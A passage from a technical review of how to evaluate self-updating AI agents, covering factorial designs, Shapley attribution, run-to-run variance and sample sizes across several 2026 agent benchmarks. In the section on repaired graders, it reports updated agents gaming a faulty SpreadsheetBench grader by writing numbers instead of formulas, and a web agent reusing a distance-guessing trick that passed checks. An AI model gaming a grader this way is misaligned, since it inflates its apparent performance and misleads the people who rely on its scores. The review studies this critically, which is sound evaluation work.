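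Lee and Zrnic prove that repeated retraining on the latest data keeps up with the changing target if outside drift is slow and the population responds only slightly to a slight change in the model. Their proof also assumes that the model is described by numbers and that its loss has a single lowest point. A harness may not meet the condition on the population's response, because one added sentence might double the amount of work a team delegates.

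D(θ) also depends only on the current version, but if the coding agent repaired tests last month, its tasks this month depend on its history as well. Some extensions of the theory allow for this. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), deploying a model can change both which cases arrive and how their outcomes depend on their features. In the coding example, a bug report with the same wording may be easier to resolve after the agent has repaired the tests. Reweighting by type corrects for changes in which cases arrive, but not for changes in how outcomes depend on features.

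### Trading agents in a changing market

EvoPathBench tests what happens to an agent's skills and memories when the tasks change in known ways. The benchmark, from *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), uses a simulated market calibrated to real cryptocurrency trades. In each episode, an agent makes three trading decisions over 24 time steps. Its score is its percentage return, minus penalties for breaking trading limits or letting losses grow too large.

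The benchmark has 1,800 streams of five episodes, and the agent may update itself after each episode. The streams follow three templates:

- In an accumulation stream, all five episodes come from one family, such as markets with a lasting trend.
- In an interference stream, two episodes from one family come first, followed by three from other families.
- In a reversal stream, three episodes follow one rule and the last two follow the opposite rule.

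In half of the benchmark, the agent's trades don't affect market prices. In the other half, the agent trades against five fixed opponents, and its orders move later prices. This split resembles the distinction between drift and induced change, but only within an episode, because the order of episodes is fixed in advance. The main results combine both kinds of market, so they don't show whether updates work less well when the agent's orders move prices.

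The researchers save a frozen checkpoint before the first episode and after each update opportunity, numbered K₀ to K₅, and test a read-only copy of each on held-out episodes. Let Y be the score of the updating agent and B the score of a baseline that stores nothing. The main measures are averages of these differences:

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Gain from updating | Y − B at the same checkpoint |
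| Effect of the stored material | Y − Y with that material switched off |
| Retention loss | max(0, Y at K₂ − Y at K₅), minus the same quantity for B |
| Revision after one update | (Y at K₄ − Y at K₃) − (B at K₄ − B at K₃) |
| Revision after two updates | (Y at K₅ − Y at K₃) − (B at K₅ − B at K₃) |

They also compare the average retention loss in the worst 10% of cases. The tests used Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 and covered nine ways of carrying experience forward. The table shows the five that write skills. "Shifted" episodes present the market data differently or change the opponents.

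| Method | Gain, similar episodes | Gain, shifted episodes | Extra loss, average | Extra loss, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | +1.60 | +0.54 | −0.21 | −1.66 |
| Trace2Skill | +0.82 | +0.29 | −0.48 | −3.14 |
| SkillOpt | +0.76 | −0.27 | +0.53 | +5.20 |
| SkillGrad | +0.56 | −0.38 | −0.22 | −2.11 |
| SkillX | +0.25 | −0.09 | −0.66 | −5.11 |

All five gained less on shifted episodes than on similar ones, and three did worse than the baseline on the shifted episodes. Lin and colleagues also tested one SkillBoost checkpoint 50 times on a single episode of each kind. It beat the baseline in 43 runs on the similar episode and two on the shifted one, so bad luck in a few runs can't explain the failure on the shifted episode.

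Some of the smaller differences in the table may be noise. Removing a skill document from the prompt should return the agent to the baseline, so the first two measures should match. For SkillOpt, however, the gain over the baseline averages about 0.25 across similar and shifted episodes, while the effect of the stored skill is −0.03.

Noise can look like forgetting here too. The baseline has nothing to forget, yet its score fell between K₂ and K₅ in 23.6% of cases. A negative extra loss may therefore mean that a method made the agent's trading steadier or that the agent kept improving, not necessarily that the method preserved a skill.

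Lin and colleagues conclude that forgetting is concentrated in a minority of paths. SkillOpt's score fell in 20.8% of cases, slightly less often than the baseline's, but by an average of 5.6 instead of 3.1. The worst tenth of cases account for about 87% of its total loss, but the same calculation gives about 81% for the baseline, so most of this concentration comes from the market and the scoring. The evidence against SkillOpt is the size of its worst losses, which averaged 12.7 compared with the baseline's 7.5 and would not show up in a count of how often scores fell.

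No method reliably revised a rule that had stopped being true. The next table shows the gain over the baseline on an episode where the new rule applies.

| Method | Before any evidence (K₃) | After one update (K₄) | After two (K₅) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | −0.28 | +0.38 | 0.00 |
| SkillOpt | +0.03 | −0.56 | +0.44 |
| Trace2Skill | +0.19 | −0.45 | +0.41 |
| Single-Evidence Memory | −0.63 | −0.16 | +0.09 |

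Single-Evidence Memory, which accepts a rule after seeing one example, had the largest revision score (0.72), mostly because it started far behind. No revision effect was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

SkillBoost tests each proposed skill on earlier tasks and rejects it if performance drops on too many of them. After one rule reversal, it rejected a proposal that improved the score on the new task by 12.1 but lowered the average on earlier tasks by 2.9. The earlier tasks followed the old rule, so a skill that suits the new rule may well do worse on them. Testing on earlier tasks can make revision difficult because it protects outdated habits as well as abilities that are still useful.

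The order of the tasks also mattered. Lin and colleagues gave three methods the same five learning episodes in three different orders and measured the final gain over the baseline.

| Method | Original order | Reversed | Another order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillOpt | +5.6 | −3.9 | +0.9 |
| SkillBoost | −0.2 | +5.9 | +0.6 |
| Consolidated Memory | +0.5 | +2.4 | +2.4 |

A different method ranks first in each order. But the skill-writing methods had only ten chances to update in each order, and without repeated runs of the same order, the effect of order can't be separated from luck.

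### When the tools change from outside

The agent's surroundings can also change while its tasks stay the same. *EVOHARNESSBENCH* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose operators keep adding tools, skills or specialist helper agents. It turned 802 existing office and software tasks into 17 streams, releasing the most commonly needed capabilities first. Each task enters at the first stage where everything it needs is available, and the agent repeats it at later stages with more options to choose from.

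In one set of tests, each stage starts with a fresh agent that has no memory. Because the agent has learned nothing, any change in its score on old tasks comes from the larger harness or from chance. The largest fall was 34.7%, for the coding agent Codex when it had to delegate to a growing pool of helpers. That is a relative fall, and Codex solved only about 5% of those tasks even when it had just the helpers it needed, so its score probably fell by less than two percentage points.

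More tools didn't always hurt. On the office tasks, an agent running GPT-5 solved 30.2% with the full catalogue of tools and 26.0% with only the tools each task required, although it used almost three times as many tokens with the full catalogue. Adding a memory method called MemToolAgent raised the full-catalogue score to 38.6%. On the other benchmark, the score was 10.1% with MemToolAgent and 12.2% without it.

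Ke and colleagues then checked whether learning while the catalogue grew had hurt MemToolAgent's performance. With the final catalogue available from the start, it scored 37.9%, about the same as before. When it learned with only the tools each task required, it scored 39.1%, and the running time fell from 23.9 hours to 17.9. For this method, adding tools gradually did little harm, and learning with a smaller set mainly saved time.

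An operator who adds 50 tools in the same week that the coding agent writes its testing skill could easily mistake the tools' effects, good or bad, for the skill's. The frozen control should therefore receive every tool the operator adds, at the same time as the updating agent.

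## How can the effects of several updates be told apart?

An agent that keeps updating itself soon has several changes, and comparing it with a frozen copy measures only their combined effect. Suppose the coding agent has two updates. A is its testing skill, and B is a note on how to start the team's test server, which also reminds the agent that tests exist. An evaluator builds four versions of the agent, with neither update, only A, only B, and both, and gives them the same tasks.

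| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 50% | 56% |
| With A | 58% | 59% |

Together, the updates raise the success rate by 9 points.

### Dividing the nine points

If the evaluator adds update A first, the score rises by 8 points, and adding B then raises it by only 1. If the evaluator adds B first, the score rises by 6 points, and adding A then raises it by 3. Removing an update from the full agent changes the score by the same amount as adding it last, so the score falls by 3 points without A and by 1 without B. Those losses sum to 4 points, less than half of the total gain of 9.

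The updates overlap because either one can prompt the agent to run the tests. The interaction measures this overlap. It is the combined score minus the score that the separate effects predict:

59 − (50 + 8 + 6) = −5

A positive interaction would mean that the updates help each other.

The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, divides the whole gain among the updates by averaging each update's contribution over every order in which the evaluator could add them. A gets (8 + 3)/2 = 5.5 points and B gets (6 + 1)/2 = 3.5.

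| Question | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| What would it add to an agent that has neither? | 8 | 6 |
| What would the present agent lose without it? | 3 | 1 |
| What is its share of the total gain? | 5.5 | 3.5 |

An operator deciding which updates to delete needs the second row. If an update must raise the score by at least 2 points to justify the extra text the model reads, the operator should delete B and keep A. Going by B's Shapley value of 3.5, the operator would keep both, although adding or removing B never changes the score by 3.5 points. The operator can't add the two losses to predict the effect of deleting both updates, which would lower the score by 9 points, not 4.

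*Asclepius* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured one update in two of these ways. Its agent runs a simulated emergency department, using an operating manual that another agent rewrote over ten rounds. The new manual raised the average score on a five-point scale by 0.18 on its own, and by 0.12 when the agent already had a library of treatment advice and three specialist helpers. Each version ran only once per batch of patients, so this difference could easily be due to chance. On the four batches that the rewriting agent never saw, the manual added 0.04 on its own and 0.02 with the other parts in place.

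Testing updates separately can also hide a conflict between them. *Which Agent's Skill Should Change?* (2026) describes a system that proposes new skills for each agent in a team, tests each proposal against the old team, and then installs all that pass. An operator who tested A and B this way would expect a success rate of 64% and get 59%. With a stronger negative interaction, two updates could both pass and still leave the team worse than before.

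### Testing every combination

A full factorial design tests every combination of updates. It gives every interaction between updates and each update's main effect, which is its average effect over all settings of the others. With two updates, the main effects equal the Shapley values. With three or more, they can differ because the Shapley value gives extra weight to adding an update first or last.

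*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) calculates a three-way interaction by subtracting three separate effects and the baseline from the combined score. The remainder also includes the interactions between each pair, so an evaluator needs the score for each pair to isolate the three-way interaction.

Every run in a factorial design helps to estimate every effect. If the evaluator divides 400 attempts equally among the four versions of the coding agent, they can estimate A's main effect by comparing the 200 attempts with A to the 200 without it. The interaction is a difference between two differences, so its standard error is twice as large.

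Testing every combination of k updates requires 2ᵏ versions, so five updates need 32, ten need 1,024 and twenty need more than a million. In *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering*, Baltes and Treude (2026) counted 185 settings in Claude Code's documentation. Even if each setting had only two values, the number of combinations would have 56 digits.

Many studies therefore add each part alone and then test them all together. Lin and colleagues did this with the four parts of the harness that their Agentic Harness Engineering loop produced, running six of the 16 possible combinations. As mentioned earlier, three of the parts gained a total of 11.1 points when added separately, while the full harness gained 7.3. That total leaves out the fourth part, the rewritten prompt, which lost 2.3 points on its own. Including it lowers the total to 8.8, and the remaining gap of 1.5 points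 could easily be noise.

The results on the 30 hard tasks have a similar explanation. The evolved memory alone scored 63.3%, compared with 53.3% for the full harness, and Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to parts that trigger redundant checks. However, each of the other three parts lowered the score when added alone. Adding all four separate effects to the original 51.7% predicts 51.6%, slightly below the full harness's actual score. The memory may have done best alone because the other parts lowered performance on these tasks, whether or not the parts interacted.

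### A study of all 32 combinations

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, ran a full factorial experiment on five common harness components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. These were hand-written instructions rather than self-updates. In the main experiment, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer.

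Over ten repeats, the small model scored 0.233 with only tools and 0.177 with all five components, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.023). But the effect of adding components depended on the model. In single runs, adding reflection to tools lowered the small model's score from 0.284 to 0.212 but raised a 70-billion-parameter model's from 0.369 to 0.441.

Liu then fitted two formulas to the small model's 32 scores. One adds up a separate effect for each component, and the other also includes the ten pairwise interactions. To test how well the formulas predict, Liu left out each score in turn, fitted each formula to the other 31 and predicted the missing one.

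| Formula | Fitted numbers | Variation explained, all scores | Variation predicted, left-out scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effects only | 6 | 91.6% | 87.2% |
| With pairwise interactions | 16 | 93.7% | 74.8% |

The pairwise formula fitted the known scores better than the simpler one but predicted missing scores worse, because it had more freedom to fit noise. In a balanced design like this one, the error in predicting a left-out score is the fitting error divided by 1 − p/n, where p is the number of fitted numbers and n is the number of scores. With 32 scores, this doubles the error for the pairwise formula, which has 16 fitted numbers, and raises it by 23% for the simpler formula, which has six. The pairwise formula would have needed to explain about 97% of the variation to predict as well as the simpler one.

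Liu goes too far in concluding that the effects are mainly additive and that developers can judge each component independently. A calculation from the published scores shows that the presence or absence of tools alone explains 86% of the variation. The tools component also included the command for submitting an answer, so agents without it were at a severe disadvantage. The separate effects of the other four components explain only about 40% of the remaining variation. Interactions could account for much of the rest, but 32 noisy scores are not enough to estimate them reliably.

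Some evidence also suggests that a component's effect can change sign depending on which others are present. Structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.07 when added to tools alone, but raised it by 0.09 when the agent already had tools, planning and reflection. The second result relies on a single score of 0.254 for the four-component agent. That agent averaged only 0.170 over ten repeats, so much of the reversal may have been luck.

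### Running only some of the combinations

A fractional factorial design saves runs by testing only a carefully chosen subset of the combinations of updates. The drawback is that some effects become confounded, meaning that they can't be told apart using those runs.

Suppose the evaluator adds a third update, C, which does nothing, and tests four of the eight combinations. C is present when the agent has both A and B or neither.

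| A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | 50% |
| Yes | No | No | 58% |
| No | Yes | No | 56% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 59% |

The two versions with C average 54.5%, and the two without it average 57%. The whole 2.5-point difference comes from the interaction between A and B, although it looks like a harmful effect of C.

Statisticians grade these designs by "resolution". This one has resolution III, so it confounds main effects with pairwise interactions. A resolution IV design avoids that but confounds some pairwise interactions with one another. With a resolution V design, an evaluator can estimate all the main effects and pairwise interactions by assuming that interactions among three or more updates are negligible.

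Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, used a resolution IV design to test four aids for a coding agent that writes input files for GEOS, a simulator of underground rock and fluids. The aids were a search tool for the documentation, a check that stops the agent from finishing with an invalid file, a validator it can call while working, and a memory of useful GEOS terms. They ran eight of the 16 combinations three times each on 17 tasks and scored each file from 0 to 1 by its similarity to a correct one.

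| Aids switched on | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.910 |
| Search, memory | 0.885 |
| Final check, memory | 0.919 |
| Search, final check | 0.857 |
| Validator, memory | 0.921 |
| Search, validator | 0.893 |
| Final check, validator | 0.917 |
| All four | 0.885 |

Each aid is on in four rows and off in the other four, and every pair of aids appears in all four on/off combinations. The four versions with search average 0.880 and the four without it average 0.917, so the main effect of search is −0.037. The other three main effects are within 0.011 of zero.

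The design can't separate an interaction between search and the final check from one between the validator and memory. The contrast that measures both is −0.010, about as large as the small main effects. A difference this small is within the variation between runs, so it may not reflect either interaction.

The best combination may also be missing from the fraction. Ho and colleagues separately tested the final check, validator and memory together, which they describe as the best combination predicted by the main effects. The published effects predict 0.923 for it, but it scored 0.911, almost the same as the agent with no aids. (By the same calculation, the validator and memory without the final check should do slightly better, at 0.930. That version was already among the eight and scored 0.921.)

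Baltes and Treude plan a resolution V experiment with 16 of the 32 combinations of five harness extensions, including a to-do list and a planning mode. The design's weak point is its assumption that interactions among three or more extensions are negligible. Liu found signs of a three-way interaction among tools, reasoning and reflection, although the estimate was very uncertain. If Liu had run only half of the combinations, chosen in the same way, this interaction would have looked like one between planning and memory.

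### Taking parts out of a finished harness

An evaluator can also start with the finished harness and remove one part at a time. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Harness²* with a system that rewrites the harness for each new task, using a library of earlier harnesses and lessons. On a set of coding, web and office tasks, the improved harnesses averaged 80.8 points, 8.4 more than the original.

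| Part removed | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | 75.5 | 5.3 |
| Scripts | 77.1 | 3.7 |
| Prompt-related text | 79.3 | 1.5 |

The losses sum to 10.5 points, more than the whole gain. The losses for A and B summed to less than the gain because those updates overlapped. Here the parts may depend on one another, although noise could also explain the 2-point gap. In this system, a skill can call a script, and the standing instructions tell the agent when to load each skill, so removing one part can disable another.

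Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Skill Worth?*, point out that removing a part that other parts need measures "breakage rather than contribution". To value the parts of a single skill, they use a version of the Shapley value that adds parts only in orders where every partial skill still makes sense. If note B called a script contained in skill A, the only valid order would be A then B, so A would get 8 points and B would get 1. In some runs, they also replace missing parts with neutral text of the same length, to separate the value of the content from the effect of a longer prompt.

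This takes many runs. Testing both ways of removing a part from a 50-part skill, with ten orders and 40 tasks, would require 40,800 attempts. Li and colleagues reduce that to about 1,900 by using eight tasks per order and stopping once a partial skill scores about as well as the full one. *AEL* (2026), a self-updating system, has only three modules, so it can calculate Shapley values from all eight combinations, but its main version gives each module a third of the credit.

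Xu and colleagues removed the parts without rerunning the improvement process, so their results show how much the finished harnesses relied on skills. They don't show how well the system would have done if it had never been able to write skills, because it might have put the same advice into the prompt instead. In a separate test with a smaller budget, they reran the process with the library turned off, and the score fell from 77.5 to 74.4. That comparison includes whatever the system did to make up for the missing library.

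### When one update leads to another

A self-updating agent may write B only because it already has A. In the example, the testing skill makes the coding agent try to run the tests. It finds that the test server is off, works out how to start it and saves the instructions as B. Suppose an agent with A always writes B, while an agent without A writes it in 20% of runs.

| Comparison | Score with A | Score without A | Effect of A |
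|---|---|---|---|
| Delete A and keep B | 59% | 56% | 3.0 |
| Block B in both agents | 58% | 50% | 8.0 |
| Rerun history without A | 59% | 51.2% | 7.8 |

The 51.2% is an average over agents that write B anyway (56%) and agents that don't (50%). Blocking B measures A's direct effect, and rerunning history measures its total effect.

Deleting an update shows only what it adds to the present harness. Here the result greatly understates the value of having written A, because the agent still has a note that it would probably never have written without A.

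A factorial design doesn't solve this problem. The evaluator can build an agent that has B without A, and its 56% score is a fair test of B's contents. But the design weights that version equally with the others, even though an agent left to itself would rarely end up with B alone. Even the fixed-order Shapley calculation, which assigns 8 points to A and 1 to B, gives A no credit for leading the agent to write B.

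The evaluator can rerun history by forking the agent just before A, blocking A in one copy, and letting both copies go on updating. Replaying the old log without A's file isn't enough, because that log contains B. The evaluator needs several reruns, since the agent may write B in some but not in others, or may write a different note.

### Tossing a coin for each proposed update

An evaluator could run many copies of the agent and randomly decide whether each copy adopts each update it proposes, which avoids rerunning history for every update. No published study of self-updating agents appears to have done this, but health researchers use a similar design called a micro-randomised trial.

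In such a trial, an app randomises each participant repeatedly. *Designing m-Health interventions for precision mental health support* gives the example of a daily medication reminder, which could mean more than 100 randomisations per person in four months. *Personalizing digital mental health* calls the design a sequential full factorial. Every day for 60 days, its trial randomly chose one of seven message options, including no message, and one of three times of day, then asked for a mood rating three hours after each message. The main analysis usually averages an effect over the whole trial, but researchers can also check whether the effect changes over time. *Reminder Strategies to Improve Meal-Logging Adherence* describes a plan to look for signs that people stop responding to reminders.

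For the coding agent, the evaluator would start many copies from one saved state. Whenever a copy proposed an update, the evaluator would toss a fair coin to decide whether to install it. To estimate update A's effect after 20 tasks, the evaluator would take the copies that proposed A and compare those that received it with those that didn't, 20 tasks after the toss. Repeating the comparison after fewer or more tasks would show whether the effect grows or fades.

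With the same figures as before, all copies that adopt A later propose B and half of them adopt it, so they average 58.5%. Among the copies that reject A, a fifth propose B and half of those adopt it, so the copies that reject A average 50.6%. The estimated effect of A is therefore 7.9 points. This estimate includes A's influence on whether the agent proposes B, and the evaluator doesn't need to identify that influence in advance.

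The coin for B gives an estimate of 1.8 points, because B adds 1 point to copies with A and 6 to copies without it, and five out of six proposals of B come from copies with A. This estimate weights the two cases by how often the agent proposes B in each, whereas B's Shapley value of 3.5 weights them equally.

*Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* notes that a micro-randomised trial can need fewer participants than a full factorial design. This advantage comes from observing many separate responses in each person, so a persistent update largely removes it. *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing trial designs, recommends micro-randomised trials for the short-term effects of brief interventions, such as whether a prompt prevents a smoker from lapsing in the next three hours. An update may affect every later task, so the evaluator has to compare many copies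 rather than one copy at many moments. Forty copies doing 100 tasks each would require 4,000 attempts, compared with 200 for a single fork.

A company could avoid most of those extra attempts by randomising updates across agents that already work for different teams. It would then pay in lost improvements. Suppose that each agent proposes ten updates worth 1 point each, with no interactions. An agent that adopts half of them will end up 5 points behind one that adopts them all. Raising the adoption rate to 80% would reduce that loss to 2 points, but the trial would need about 56% more agents for the same precision, because fewer would be rejecting each update. (If many of the proposals were harmful, rejecting some of them would be a benefit.)

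The copies will also diverge, so the fifth proposal may be a memory in one copy and a new tool in another. Comparing the copies that adopted their fifth proposal with those that rejected it estimates the value of adopting whatever the agent suggests at that point. To compare memories with tools, the evaluator should label each proposal before tossing the coin, so that the toss can't influence the label.

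## How many runs does a reliable answer take?

Copies of an agent that start from the same saved state can write different updates and so differ in ability. Suppose three copies of the coding agent each work through the same 100 tasks. One writes a good testing skill, one writes a vague reminder and one writes nothing useful. Averaged over many tests, the three copies solve 60%, 57% and 53% of new tasks. This spread in true quality is run-to-run variation, with standard deviation τ. If the evaluator then tests the first copy three more times without letting it learn, it may score 58%, 63% and 60%. This spread is evaluation noise, with standard deviation σ.

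### Splitting the variance

Let Y be the true quality of the agent that one run of the updating process produces, meaning its average score over endless tests. A single test gives Y + ε, where ε is the noise. The noise averages zero for every agent, good or bad, so it is uncorrelated with Y and the two variances add:

Variance of one score = τ² + σ²

If some agents are noisier than others, σ² is the average of their noise variances.

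Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, estimated both parts of the variance by repeating the whole updating process several times and testing each resulting agent M times. The variance between tests of the same agent, averaged over agents, estimates σ². The variance between the agents' mean scores estimates τ² + σ²/M, because each mean still contains some test noise. Subtracting the estimate of σ²/M gives an estimate of τ².

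Suppose σ² is 15, each agent takes eight tests, and the agents' mean scores have a variance of 3.9. Then τ² is 3.9 − 15/8, or about 2, and a single score has a total variance of about 17.

### One agent or a whole method

An operator deciding whether to keep one updated agent can ignore τ because that agent already exists. Testing it M times reduces the noise variance to σ²/M. But a developer who recommends an updating method to other people is making a claim about agents that don't exist yet. Each complete run of the method produces one such agent, so the run is the unit of analysis, and testing the same agent more times doesn't increase the sample size.

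Zeng and colleagues estimated σ at 2.2 points and τ at 12.3 when the harness-rewriting method Meta-Harness worked with a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, on questions about US Treasury documents. Testing one of those agents 20 times would measure its score to within about half a point, but another run of Meta-Harness could easily produce an agent 15 points better or worse. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ was usually below 2 points and σ was around 4, so extra tests of each agent were much more useful there.

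Published error bars often cover only σ. *RecurSciBench* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) let four self-improving systems learn from scientific data tasks and then tested them on 20 new ones. Each system learned separately from six sets of tasks, which produced 24 evolved agents. Their overall scores changed by between −3.34% and +2.62%, and half of the changes were negative. The standard errors come from testing each agent up to three times per task, but each system learned from each set only once. After learning from chemistry tasks, EvoScientist rose from 0.505 to 0.541 on physics tasks. Even if that agent is better at physics, learning from the same chemistry tasks again might not produce a similar improvement.

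EvoScientist's overall score was higher than its initial score after each of the six sets, but the six gains aren't independent replications because they are all measured against that same initial score. The initial score had a standard error of about 0.006, and the average gain was only about 0.005, so a low initial score due to chance could have produced all six gains.

### Why resampling the tasks can't reveal τ

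Researchers often calculate a confidence interval by bootstrapping over tasks. They draw a new list of tasks at random from the ones they used, allowing repeats, and recalculate the result. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Xia and colleagues did this for RRSI, their method for evolving harnesses, and paired the results by task, using the same draws for the old and new harness. The gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was 6.0 points, with an interval from 4.3 to 9.3.

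That interval describes how much the gain depends on which tasks the benchmark happens to contain. Every draw reuses results from the same evolved harness, so no draw contains information about the harness a second run would have produced.

Suppose half of a method's runs produce an agent that solves 70% of tasks, and the other half produce one that solves 50%. A developer runs the method once, gets the better agent and tests it on 1,000 tasks. The bootstrap interval will be about 67% to 73%, although the method's average is 60%. Testing that agent on more tasks would only narrow the interval around 70%.

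### The sample-size formula

Suppose researchers run two updating methods N times each and test every resulting agent once. If both methods have the same variances, the difference between their average scores has a variance of 2(τ² + σ²)/N, and its standard error is the square root of that.

A test at the 5% level calls the difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference Δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. Setting Δ to 2.8 standard errors and rearranging gives:

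N ≥ 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(τ² + σ²)/Δ²

With a total variance of 17 and a true difference of 3.4 points, N is 2 × 7.84 × 17/11.56, or about 23 runs of each method. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many runs. The formula treats the variances as known, so researchers who estimate them from the same runs need about one more run per method.

Testing each agent M times replaces σ² with σ²/M. The table uses the variances from the earlier example, σ² = 15 and τ² = 2.

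| Tests of each agent | Variance of its mean score | Runs needed per method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 23 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 15 | 3 | 4 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 3 |

If one run of the method costs as much as c tests, the cheapest number of tests per agent, M, is about √(cσ²/τ²). When a run costs as much as ten tests, this works out to nine tests per agent and five runs per method. Each method then costs as much as 95 tests, compared with 253 for 23 runs tested once each.

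On Terminal-Bench, one run of an updating method used about 43 million tokens. At that rate, comparing two methods with 23 runs each would take about two billion tokens, not counting any final testing.

### What 1,030 runs found

The difference of 3.4 points is the median lead of a paper's own method over its strongest rival, across 171 results from nine papers on updating methods that Zeng and colleagues surveyed. The middle half of the leads fell between 1.2 and 6.6 points. None of the results had an error bar, and only six were averages over several runs.

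To test whether leads of that size are meaningful, they ran seven methods on up to six models and four benchmarks. They repeated each combination at least eight times and tested every resulting agent eight or 16 times, for a total of 1,030 runs and over 2.1 million test attempts. The table shows how many runs per method would be needed to detect a lead of each size if each agent were tested once. The last column shows how often one run per method would identify the best of four methods that edit prompts, skills or memories.

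| Benchmark | 1.2-point lead | 3.4-point lead | 6.6-point lead | Best of four identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench (editing workbooks) | 33 | 5 | 2 | 67% |
| OfficeQA (Treasury documents) | 75 | 10 | 3 | 51% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 152 | 19 | 6 | 73% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 181 | 23 | 6 | 33% |

A single run on Terminal-Bench is barely better than a random guess, which would be right 25% of the time. Zeng and colleagues also compared 341 pairs on the same model and benchmark, where each pair was either two methods or a method and the original agent. In 217 pairs, the difference was smaller than one standard deviation of a single-run comparison.

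### Gains that disappeared with a repaired grader

Some gains are too large for noise to explain. On SpreadsheetBench, updated agents gained 29 to 38 points. But the grader didn't calculate formulas and treated them as blank, so an agent could pass many more tasks by writing numbers in the cells instead. When the researchers added one sentence telling the original agent to do this, its score rose by 26 to 40 points.

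They repeated this test on other benchmarks, using whichever instruction seemed most responsible for the gain. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark, that one-sentence instruction recovered a median of 90% of the gain. They then repaired the faulty graders, for example by calculating the formulas or accepting correct answers in a different format, and rescored the same agents. The median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

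These results fit the "resolution hypothesis" of the paper's title, which is that updating methods stall because noisy scores can't identify the good changes, not because the methods fail to propose any. The noise can hide an honest improvement worth 3 points but not a trick worth 30. On SpreadsheetBench, all eight runs of one method, SkillOpt-Lite, discovered the rule about writing numbers when the grader was faulty. With the repaired grader, the rule was still worth about 6 points because the repair software couldn't calculate some formulas. But 6 points is only two or three of the 39 tasks used to choose between versions, and two of 12 new agents kept the behaviour.

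Some large gains survived, including 5.5 to 7.6 points on HotpotQA, which agents kept because they had become better at finding the right articles. On ALFWorld, two harness-rewriting methods gained between 16 and 32 points with two of the models, and the researchers found no flaw in the grader. Most of that gain probably came from changing one setting in the original harness, which kept only the last two steps of the agent's history. In one run, that change alone gained 29 points.

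### Good candidates that selection missed

Zeng and colleagues had a model write 100 skills based on ten Terminal-Bench tasks. They tried each skill 16 times on each of ten other tasks. The best skill averaged 57.5%, and the whole set averaged 49.2%.

Luck alone could produce that lead of 8.3 points. The best of 100 equally good skills would finish roughly 6 to 10 points above the average, depending on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. A better comparison accounts for this luck by simulating skills that are all equally good. Picking the best skill separately for each task gave an estimated success rate of 61.8%, against 58.4% in the simulations. The skills do seem to differ, but choosing perfectly for each task adds only about 3 points beyond luck.

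Another experiment used a second set of 100 skills to test whether common selection rules could find the better ones. Each rule used one attempt per skill and task, or two in some cases, and the remaining attempts were used to estimate the skill's true quality. Choosing by success or failure picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time. Language models that read the full record of the attempt did no better, at 45% to 49%.

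A result close to 50% is almost inevitable with so little information. Suppose one skill gives a 60% chance of solving a task and another gives 50%. After one attempt each, the better skill wins 30% of the time, the worse one wins 20%, and they tie 50%. If ties are broken at random, even the best possible reading of the results identifies the better skill only 55% of the time. Most updating loops test a candidate on more than one task. With one attempt at each of 18 tasks, the same 10-point advantage would lead to the right choice about 73% of the time, but a 3-point advantage would do so only about 57% of the time.

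Results from real loops are therefore more informative. Zeng and colleagues retested the successive versions from repeated runs of two methods, GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite, on two models. They tested each version eight times on the same 18 tasks the loops had used for selection. The loops had recorded gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points, but on retesting the changes ranged from −3.2 to +0.4 points. With 18 tasks, one extra success adds 5.6 points, so a version could look like a clear improvement after one or two lucky results. The loop then kept that version and searched for one that scored even higher.

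The same mistakes make separate runs diverge. All runs of a method start with the same agent, so τ is zero at first. By the last round, it had grown to between 2 and 5 points on these tasks.

If noise is the problem, better measurement inside the loop should help. In a further experiment with 16 runs of SkillOpt-Lite, averaging 16 attempts per validation task instead of relying on one raised the mean final score from 61.4% to 64.4%. With single attempts, a mediocre version sometimes scored 80% by luck, and no later candidate could beat it. This is encouraging, although the result has no published standard error and the extra testing made each decision 16 times as expensive. (Sequential acceptance tests, which stop as soon as the evidence is clear, are one way to save attempts.)

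### Three runs and a change of order

Ye and colleagues examined two methods that build up a written memory, ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory. They ran GPT-5-mini agents on 12 groups of web-browsing tasks and repeated each run three times. The standard deviation between runs was higher with memory than without it in 17 of 24 cases, lower in five and the same in two. On 180 tasks, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points for the agent without memory and by 7.8 points for the agent with ReasoningBank.

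One set of map tasks suggests how memory can increase the spread. When the map website failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated the driving distance from the straight-line distance. The estimate was occasionally good enough to pass, so the agent saved the trick and used it again. The earlier a run happened to save it, the more often the agent used it later.

However, three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. The table shows the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation as a multiple of the estimate, assuming normally distributed scores.

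| Runs | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 0.74 | 1.5 |

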